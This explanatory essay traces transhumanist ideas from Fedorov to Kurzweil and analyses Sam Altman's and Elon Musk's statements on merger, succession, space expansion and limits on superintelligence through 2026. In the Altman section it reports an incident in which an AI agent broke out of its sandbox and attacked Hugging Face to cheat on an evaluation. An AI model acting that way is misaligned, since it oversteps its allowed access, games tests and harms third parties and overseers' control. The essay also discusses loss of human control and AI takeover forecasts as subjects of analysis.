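# What AI leaders say superintelligence is for: posthuman and cosmic aims, and how they have been interpreted

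## The futures AI leaders describe, and how to read their statements

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders have described what they think will follow. Some promise abundance, with machines doing most of the work and people still in charge. Some, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, have also talked about people merging with machines, machines succeeding humanity, or intelligence spreading through space. Critics take such remarks as evidence of the industry's real purpose. Others take them as marketing, or as speculation about a distant future.

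Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a level below superintelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Companies define AGI differently, so two executives who predict it for the same year may be predicting different things. Many expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does the research that produces a stronger AI, the stronger AI does the research for the next one, and so on. If that loop runs fast enough, it ends in the singularity, the point after which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to predict. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend, whether or not those goals are good.

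### Where the ideas came from

Most of the futures AI executives now describe were in print decades before OpenAI existed. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian thinker, taught that humanity's "common task" was to raise the dead by scientific means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov* describes his goal as a heaven shared by everyone who ever lived. *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (Siddiqi, 2016) explains the practical reasons his plan included space. Fedorov believed that the particles of the dead had scattered through the universe, so people would have to collect them, and that the risen generations would need somewhere to live. He wrote that "without possession of heavenly space the co-existence of all generations is impossible".

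Writers now group Fedorov with the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and others as "Russian cosmists", but that label dates only from about 1970, and the tradition is looser than it suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fedorov as the young Tsiolkovsky's teacher and mentor. Siddiqi found that in his handwritten autobiography, Tsiolkovsky recalled only having noticed Fedorov in a library, whereas in the published version the two men meet. Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne with getting him interested in rockets. Anyone who traces an AI executive's remarks to an old book could likewise mistake similar ideas for evidence of influence.

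The British biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the word "transhumanism". In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), he described humanity as "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", and summed up the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". According to Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, Huxley had already used the term in a private note and a lecture in 1951, and the French engineer Jean Coutrot had used it in 1937. Huxley's 1957 essay does not mention thinking machines. His methods were education, a better social environment, population policy and techniques of spiritual development. Dunér also documents his long support for eugenics. Transhumanists today share Huxley's ambition but rely much more on engineering, and hold that people should use technology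 to go beyond human biological limits.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That proviso is an early form of the alignment problem, and later writers often omit it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, ends the quotation just before it, as does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence.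 Good also wanted the machine built soon, and his abstract opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, centred his vision of the future on machines succeeding humans. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) reasoned that people pass on both genes and culture, and that machines already carry much of the culture. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can continue without genes. He called the resulting world "postbiological" and described humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but said this was "not oblivion".

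The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word goes back to a remark by John von Neumann, but Vinge read him as referring to ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, the essential element was the creation of minds greater than human ones. He listed several ways to create them (computers that wake up, networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, improved biology) and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that it might also fail to happen if people could not automate the growing complexity of hardware design, because computers would then stop improving and Good's intelligence explosion would never start.

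Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted the event for 2045 and described it as a merger of human and machine intelligence. By then the idea had an organised following. Max More and Tom Morrow had started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropians as people who seek to increase "extropy", a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism academically respectable. Bostrom, whose argument about the moral loss caused by delay still figures in disputes over how fast to build AI, reports that transhumanists never agreed about the singularity. Some thought it likely, while others expected no sudden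 change. Critics have since grouped several of these movements with some newer ones under the acronym TESCREAL.

### Four futures

**Abundance with people in charge.** In this future, machines do most of the work, and people own, tax or govern them. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, argued that when robots displace nearly all labour, money will pile up with the owners of robot industries, and everyone else will be unable to afford what the robots make. As a remedy, James Albus, a government automation expert, had proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec himself proposed taxing the robot companies and gradually lowering the pension age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, and their makers would build the law into their motives so that they had no wish to cheat. Human control looks less secure, though, because Moravec also expected companies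 competing for customers to understand human psychology so well that they would manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

In a **merger**, human minds join with AI through brain implants, uploading or deep dependence. Uploading means transferring a mind to a computer. Bostrom describes scanning a brain in fine detail, perhaps in thin slices, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, adding computational models of each type of neuron, and running the result on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive this. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than creating pure AI, and had hoped it would be safer. He gave up that hope, in part because a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified creature that evolved through millions of years of deadly competition.

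**Succession.** AI takes humanity's place as the main intelligence. Most people who discuss this dread it, while a successionist welcomes it.

**Expansion into space.** In this future, intelligence, human or artificial, spreads beyond Earth and uses the matter and energy it finds there. Executives who describe it often use the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by their energy use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation uses the entire output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of its galaxy. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity now consumes, so reaching Type II would require industry on the scale of the solar system.

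The four futures can coexist. Moravec fitted them all into one essay by giving them different places and dates. In his account, people on Earth around 2050 live on the proceeds of the robot economy. Anyone who wants to become a machine may do so, but must give up legal standing as a human being, the vote and the subsidised income, and leave the planet with a severance payment. After 2100, the superintelligence that is too dangerous for Earth grows freely in space. Moravec wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will in the end have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, so the distinction between succession and merger is partly a choice of words.

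Alignment is also compatible with more than one future. An aligned AI could run an economy for human owners, help people merge with it, build settlements around other stars, or do all three if its makers wanted that. People usually fear succession, in which machines inherit the world, as the result of alignment failing, but a maker who wanted succession could in principle align an AI to that end too. An executive who promises to align superintelligence has therefore not said what they want it for. Enthusiasm for space is also not evidence that an executive wants humanity replaced.

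### Forecast, fear, hope, aim and commitment

In his essay, Vinge predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also names the physical extinction of the human race as a possibility, and says the best anyone could ask for is that humans become their own successors. These are a forecast, a fear and a hope about the same event, so a critic could give a different impression of Vinge's views by quoting any one of them alone.

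Two further kinds of statement ask more of the speaker. With an aim, the speaker is trying to bring the thing about. With a binding commitment, someone else can hold the speaker to it. Suppose the head of an AI company utters some version of the invented sentence "most minds will be digital":

| Kind | Wording | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "By 2100 most minds will be digital." | An answer to an interviewer who asked about the next century |
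| Fear | "If we carry on like this, most minds will be digital and nobody will have voted for it." | Testimony to legislators about the risks of AI |
| Hope | "I'd love to think that one day most minds will be digital, and free of disease." | A personal essay |
| Aim | "We are building a world in which most minds will be digital." | A mission statement, or a talk to new recruits |
| Commitment | "The company shall spend a tenth of its revenue on uploading until most minds are digital." | A contract that another party can enforce |

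The same sentence can mean different things in different settings. It is a warning in a list of risks, close to an aim on a banner at a company meeting, and perhaps only a guess in a podcast.

A cautious reader treats a statement about the future as only a forecast unless there is evidence that it is more. To count as a hope, it needs some sign that the speaker approves of the outcome. Bostrom gives one explicitly in *Transhumanist Values*, where he writes that transhumanists "hope" to become posthuman, by which he means "beings with vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". An aim requires a stated intention, which is easier to believe when plans, money or staff support it. A commitment requires somebody with the power to enforce it. Any conditions are also part of the statement. For example, Good's prediction about the last invention sounds much more optimistic without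 its clause about control. The date matters too, because a person may fear an outcome one year and work towards it ten years later.

The rule is harder to apply to executives than to professors, because the head of an AI company who predicts digital minds may employ the people who will make them. The forecast is therefore stronger evidence of what the company might do. It still doesn't show that the speaker wants the outcome, since someone can believe a technology is coming regardless and build it in the hope of making it go less badly.

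The strength of evidence about motive also depends on its source. A published essay shows what a leader chose to say after time to think, but the leader may have wanted to impress readers. An interview is less rehearsed, but the interviewer picks the subject, and an offhand answer can look like doctrine in print. A securities filing is good evidence of what a company will stand behind, because a company that misleads investors can face legal liability, but lawyers draft it and it shows little about any one person's private wishes. Court records are the best check on public statements because they can contain testimony under oath and messages that nobody meant to publish. However, the parties select this evidence in order to win, and a witness's memory of a conversation is weaker evidence than a message written at the time. Surveys measure how common a view is in a group, though the results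 depend on who answered and how the questions were worded, and they cannot establish what a particular executive believes. Academic text analysis can find patterns across hundreds of speeches and posts that a reader with a few favourite quotations would miss, but it uses the same public statements, and counting phrases cannot distinguish a leader who repeats one for effect from a leader who means it.

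## Sam Altman's essays and interviews, 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and has written about superhuman AI since before OpenAI existed. Most of the essays appeared on his personal blog, where he chose the subjects himself. Over eleven years he went from warning of human extinction to recommending that humans merge with AI, and then to promising abundance. By the end of 2026 he was asking for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

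### The 2015 posts

In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), written while he headed the startup investment firm Y Combinator, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger, but one unlikely to kill everybody. In his view, the machine would not have to be malicious. It could take resources that people depend on while pursuing some other goal, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He also expected that someone would eventually give a program the goal "survive and reproduce", and thought that surviving would help a program achieve many other goals anyway.

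Altman then wrote that if humans were no longer the fittest species, they might disappear, and that in some sense this would be "the system working as designed". A successionist could agree with that, but Altman added that, as a human, "I feel we should fight it". In 2015, then, he feared succession and wanted to prevent it.

In the sequel, reprinted on the forum LessWrong in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts*, Altman asked governments to regulate the field. He suggested, among other things, that past a certain checkpoint, self-improving software should need human intervention before each new iteration.

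His best-known remark from that year is much more flippant. As Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, Altman told a conference in June that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that some great companies would come along first. The fear was real, since he had already set it out at length, though the remark sounds like a joke and would be poor evidence on its own. In the same interview he said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

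### The argument of "The Merge"

In 2017, two years after OpenAI's founding, Altman published *The Merge*, his fullest statement on what should become of humanity. It opens by saying that a popular topic in Silicon Valley is what year humans and machines will merge or, if they don't, what year AI or a genetically enhanced species will surpass humans. Altman reported that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He gave no date of his own, but thought it would probably happen sooner than most people think.

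He believed the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people did and when, social media feeds determining how they felt, and search engines determining what they thought. He used the term "co-evolution" for a process in which AI changes people, people improve the AI, and the AI finds ways to make better chips for running more AI. He doubted that anyone could stop this, because he thought science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces unless humanity destroyed itself first.

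Altman then argued for merging on the grounds that two species will come into conflict when both want the same thing and only one can have it. Humans and superhuman AI would both want to be "the dominant species on the planet and beyond". His solution was for them to become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", so he judged a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described was succession, in which humans would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He closed by calling for worldwide coordination, which he said does not happen quickly.

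In the essay, Altman both predicts a merger and hopes for one, and he treats succession as the outcome to avoid. Merger is not quite an aim, because he gave no plan for bringing it about and admitted that people had not yet worked out what a successful one looks like.

The weakest premise is that AI will want to be dominant. Altman did not defend it in 2017, although his 2015 post gives the reason that survival and resources are useful for most goals. Anyone who thinks engineers can build a very capable AI without such drives does not need a merger to prevent the conflict. Altman also used the word "merge" so broadly that it covered both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which makes it easy to say that the merge has started. But a person and a chatbot who are friends may still want different things, so only a much deeper union would remove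 the conflict that worried him.

### Abundance, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the essays that followed Altman wrote mostly about a future of abundance with people in charge. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), published on OpenAI's website, he said the company wanted AGI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe". He also warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and suggested that the leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used to train new models.

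*The Intelligence Age* (2024) is mainly a forecast. Altman thought superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days" and expected triumphs such as fixing the climate or founding a space colony to become commonplace eventually. He listed expansion into space as one benefit among several and did not present it as the purpose of superintelligence. In *Reflections* (January 2025), he again stated an aim. He wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning towards superintelligence for the sake of a "glorious future", which consisted mostly of faster science and greater prosperity.

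Altman (2025) made the forecast more personal in *Three Observations*, a February blog post, writing that in a decade perhaps everyone on Earth would be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. In September, in *Abundant Intelligence*, he described a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That aim has partners and engineering behind it, but he undertook only to build computing capacity. He wrote that ten gigawatts of it would "maybe" lead to a cure for cancer.

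### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman returned to the merge in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

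Altman kept much of the 2017 essay. He still described the change as gradual, writing that "the merge happens slowly". High-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might arrive around 2035, he wrote, at about the time space colonization begins. At least some people would probably decide to "plug in", while many would choose to live much as they do now. But he dropped the argument that merging was necessary, and no longer described two species competing for dominance or humans as a bootloader. He presented merger as a forecast and as an option for people who wanted it, with little sign of whether he hoped for it.

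Alignment had taken over the job that merging did in 2017, which was to keep people and machines from wanting incompatible things. Altman proposed a plan in two steps:

1. Solve the alignment problem, so that developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term.
2. Then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom, within broad bounds for society to decide.

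Altman's example of misaligned AI was social media feeds, which exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. In 2017 he had cited the same feeds as evidence that the merge was under way. By his later standard, the merge began with a failure of alignment, so people who want more of it need to explain why the later stages would go better.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, attacked both the merge and the plan. He compared the merge to chess. After computers learned to beat humans, teams of humans and computers could still beat computers alone for a brief period, but then the humans added nothing. If AI alone does a job better than a person connected to AI, employers have no reason to want the person. The comparison is a strong objection to the hope that merging will keep people economically useful. It applies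 less directly to the 2017 argument, which was about avoiding a fight, but it still raises a problem. If the human members of the "one team" contribute nothing, its unity depends entirely on the AI's goodwill.

Mowshowitz objected that Altman gave no method for the first step of his plan and that the second step conflicts with the first. If every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants, it is unclear how much freedom individual users have, or who decides what the collective wants. He also asked how people would avoid gradually losing power when the most capable agents are AIs, even if those AIs were widely distributed. Altman had left these matters to a conversation that society should start soon, and Mowshowitz accused him of avoiding that conversation himself. His one concession to Altman was that anyone who names the painful trade-offs early invites attack from every side. Omitting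 the method is perhaps forgivable in a short essay, but leaving open who decides is harder to excuse, because distributing a technology widely does not settle what its users may do with it.

In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Émile Torres, who helped coin the acronym TESCREAL, noted that Altman describes a wonderful good case and a bad case of "lights out for all of us", and argued that the good case would also end in humanity's extinction. The evidence is *The Merge*, in which Altman wrote that people will "design our own descendants". This reading of the essay is defensible if merged beings no longer count as human, which Altman never addressed, and if everybody merges. It fits *The Gentle Singularity* poorly, because most people in that essay remain unmerged.

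One investment gives Torres's reading some support. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI led an investment in January 2026 in Merge Labs, Altman's own brain-computer interface startup, and describes it as a prophecy turned into a prospectus. This is the best evidence that merger is among Altman's aims, because a leader who puts his company's money into brain interfaces is doing more than forecasting them. It doesn't show how deep a merger he wants, and someone could back the same startup for its medical uses or for profit.

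### Freedom, safety and the "happy pet"

In 2026 Altman talked less about what people might become and more about who would be in charge. In *Our principles*, published in April, he promised people more agency and warned about concentrated power. On 1 May he posted that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted the post with *The Merge* and argued that until very recently Altman had not expected humanity to exist in its current form for long. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because Altman had already treated replacement as the bad outcome in 2017, and "augment" could include brain interfaces. He also rejected a fully automated version of abundance in a note with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which TechRadar covered in *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, a headline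 taken from the note.

In July, Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) paired the remark with an incident from the week before, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group replied that the agent had been pursuing a task that humans set, had not tried to sustain itself, and had stopped when OpenAI shut it down. Altman still expected superintelligence to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

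In the Chinese transcript of that interview, 茄子's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman names "AI authoritarianism" as one of the largest risks, by which he means a few people or companies coming to believe they need to control the world. He argues that every time people have traded freedom for safety, they have ended up worse off in the long run.

He repeated the point in August to the podcaster David Senra. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quoted him as saying that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". He worried that AI might escape control, but also that frightened people would give up "a lot of liberty for safety" to prevent it. SiliconANGLE took this as a thinly veiled attack on Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, so commercial rivalry may explain some of the emphasis. TechRadar's *The right approach is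 for people to deeply control the future* quoted him as wanting society and the models to "co-evolve". In 2017 he had described co-evolution as happening to people whether they liked it or not, but he now wanted them to steer it.

By September Altman was putting more weight on safety. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called the sandbox escape OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He said the company should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible case that the model was aligned with human intent and that people could control and monitor it. An unreleased OpenAI system had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and he said he had not expected that so soon.

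He also became more critical of what his industry was offering people. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an October conversation with John Collison of the payments company Stripe, he said that the field had done a poor job of explaining why the benefits justify the risks. He said people heard that AI might one day cure cancer and that they would have no job and no control over their own future. In December he said that the direction was wrong too. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese transcript of his interview on the a16z podcast, he said the industry had implied that people would get material abundance in exchange for their freedom, their agency and their ability to shape the future. He compared this to life as a "happy pet", which is close to the life that people lead in Moravec's robot economy.

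### The call for limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that human empowerment and control are both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They said the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

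They used perplexity as the measure, as Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI uses its logarithm, called the loss, on a set of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. He wanted companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring what models do.

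Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word, which lowers their score per fragment, so a naive comparison would make them look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, raised a more serious problem on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief, he warned that if companies cap only this early stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards models for good outputs, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. This is strong evidence that a cap on perplexity alone would miss large gains. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the objection doesn't rule out the general idea.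 Another problem is that Altman wants a limit relative to people, and a loss score on computer code has no defined human level.

The proposal is also far from a binding commitment. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd that the head of one of the biggest AI companies should complain about the speed of AI. Altman and Brockman answered that a company acting alone would fall behind, so they wanted shared rules. They added that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If so, a company can slow down alone for a while, and the argument for shared rules is about how long it can do so without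 falling too far behind.

Altman explained his reasoning on the a16z podcast, released on 6 December by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he told the hosts humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said we were already in it, so he evidently does not use the word for an event with a specific date. Sanders also quotes him as saying that his confidence that "nothing goes wrong for people" if someone starts full recursive self-improvement is "not super-high". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found the conclusion hard to accept. Sanders describes him as asking governments to impose the limit. In 凤凰网's transcript, he instead speaks of society and of shared limits across the industry, and says OpenAI is discussing details with other companies.

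### Reversal or slower pace

Two changes support the view that Altman has reversed his position. In 2017 he thought the arrival of superhuman AI probably could not be stopped, and now he says he would rather not build superintelligence than lose control of it. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". Seventeen months later he was saying that society must decide how far it should go. This changes how capable AI might ultimately become, as well as how fast it advances, because if society never lifted a limit, AI would permanently remain less capable than is technically possible.

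Altman does not expect that to happen. He told the a16z hosts that the cap need not be a "forever limit", because "people will get smarter". In 凤凰网's transcript, he suggests that machines may get better at explaining complex knowledge to people, and that biological breakthroughs or brain-computer interfaces may increase people's own abilities. Since the limit is relative to people, anything that raises human intelligence also raises the level of AI he would allow. The merge, which he presented in 2017 as the way to avoid a war between species, therefore still has a place in his thinking as one possible way to raise the limit on AI. In the same essay that asked for limits, he and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

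Altman had asked for limits before 2026. He proposed human checkpoints for self-improving software in 2015, worldwide coordination in 2017 and a possible agreement on computing power in 2023. In 2026, for the first time, he named a measure and his company said it had already paused once. The July and August interviews are harder to reconcile with these proposals, because a rule that stops every company from building a more capable model trades some liberty for safety. Altman could reply that the rule would restrict a few companies to preserve everyone else's freedom, but Amodei, whom he was probably criticising in August, could make the same argument.

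On balance, Altman's 2026 remarks qualify his earlier aim more than they reverse it. He still wants superintelligence and still expects some people to join with machines, but he now attaches conditions to how fast and how far AI should advance. His statement that he would rather never build superintelligence would be a reversal if the conditions went unmet and OpenAI stopped. A pause in September is some evidence that OpenAI might stop, but a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the project.

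## Elon Musk's statements and SpaceX's prospectus

Elon Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Unlike Altman, who worked out his views in essays, Musk has mostly given his in posts and interviews, where it is hard to tell a considered view from a passing one. But in 2026, some of his ideas also appeared in the prospectus SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, and in the conditions on Musk's pay.

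### From "boot loader" to "backstop"

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (Davis, 2026) opens with a post of 3 August 2014 in which Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. The word "just" leaves open the possibility that people might start up the machines and still have some further part to play. Altman used the same metaphor three years later in *The Merge*.

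For several years Musk argued that people should merge with AI. In 2016 he co-founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, and at the World Government Summit in Dubai the next year he argued for connecting brains to computers. According to ITPro's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with AI to survive*, he said computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about ten. In his view, everybody already has a digital version of themselves, but the brain communicates with it too slowly, "particularly output", and a faster connection would let people keep up. In 2018, Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* reported him saying that merging was necessary to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. In remarks collected on the quotation site organism.earth, he calls people "the biological bootloader for AI, effectively" and describes a merger as the best case.

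The bandwidth argument shows at most that brains and computers could exchange information faster. A faster connection doesn't make the brain think faster, and it gives the AI no reason to use the person's contribution. Mowshowitz made this second point against Altman with his chess comparison.

An equal partnership between humans and AI seems unlikely under Musk's later forecasts. At the Milken Institute's conference in 2024, he predicted that biological intelligence would eventually make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence. The Dukakis Institute quoted him as saying that it "can serve as a backstop, as a buffer of intelligence". A backstop is a fallback if the main system fails, so he expected people to survive in a minor role. The human population could grow even as its share of all intelligence shrank, so the percentage does not predict how many people there will be.

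In 2026 Musk extended his forecast to whether humans would stay in control of AI. In July he told The Economist that he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten, according to *Elon Musk on AI*, a forum post summarising the interview (SmokingJoe, 2026). He compared the gap between AI and people to the one between people and chimpanzees. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that keeping humans in charge of such a system was not feasible from an engineering standpoint. In the Chinese translation of that conversation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he expects superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

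Musk's remedy is to give AI a deep attachment to truth and curiosity about the universe, so that it will regard human civilisation as a valuable product of evolution. This would give humans little protection. People keep chimpanzees in reserves partly out of curiosity, but the chimpanzees have no say in how large the reserves are. Musk has sometimes predicted a better outcome for humans. In Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*, he argues that an AI which thought far enough ahead would "care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars".

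All these remarks are forecasts, and Musk told Isaacson that no individual could stop the technology, so he may expect people to lose control without wanting them to. Altman and Brockman wrote a month later that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up control, whereas Musk is building it even though he expects that people will probably lose control.

### The "sentient sun"

In the memo announcing SpaceX's purchase of xAI, Musk said the joint mission was to make a "sentient sun" in order to understand the universe and extend the light of consciousness to the stars. He used almost the same words about the stars when he announced Terafab, a project to make chips and launch data centres into orbit. He did not specify whose consciousness he meant, so the phrase could be adopted by a successionist or by someone who wants to send people to the stars.

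In physical terms, the "sentient sun" was a proposal for solar-powered computing. SpaceX had applied to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* quotes the company as calling this "a first step toward becoming a Kardashev Type II civilization". SpaceX's entire Starlink satellite internet network had about 9,600 satellites in June. An application like this sets a maximum and does not oblige SpaceX to launch any satellites.

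Musk explained the reasoning the same month in *Elon Musk* (2026), an interview conducted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. Musk said that chip output was growing almost exponentially while electricity generation outside China was nearly flat, and that gas turbine makers had sold out through 2030. A solar panel produces about five times as much power in space as it would on the ground, and needs no batteries for nighttime. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months.

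Patel objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15 per cent of the cost of a data centre, and that chips in orbit are hard to repair. Musk replied that chips which survive their first weeks are reliable, so SpaceX could test them on the ground before launch. This answers the objection about repair better than the one about cost, since even free electricity would not offset the expense of hardware that cost much more to deploy. His stronger reply was that the difficulty is getting the power at all, whatever its price.

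The scale is a further problem. Patel calculated that putting 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit in a year would take around 10,000 launches of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or more than one an hour. Musk accepted the figure, pointed out that airlines fly more often than that, and expected to launch a few hundred gigawatts a year within five years. He thought launches from Earth could reach about a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year before rocket fuel ran short. To go further, SpaceX would build a mass driver on the Moon (a track that flings cargo into space) and might then launch a petawatt (1,000 terawatts) a year.

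Even that is very far from Type II. Musk told Patel that a millionth of the Sun's energy would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity the world now generates, give or take a factor of ten. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the world generates electricity at an average of about 3.5 × 10¹² watts, so the right figure is around 100 million times, about a thousand times Musk's estimate. If capacity grew by a steady petawatt a year, reaching a millionth of the Sun's output would take some 380,000 years, and reaching all of it 380 billion. Type II makes sense as a goal only if industry in space keeps doubling, about 38 times after the first petawatt. Musk has described the first steps in some detail, but the plan for a million satellites explains very little about how anyone would complete the rest.

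### What SpaceX told investors

On 20 May, three months after the memo, SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) noted that the company's mission puts making life "multiplanetary" first. SpaceX wrote that it believed humanity's next great change would be a "resilient, perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that would eventually reach Type II on the Kardashev scale, Musk's favourite measure of progress. The filing's glossary, quoted by Fortune (2026), defined Type II in the usual way.

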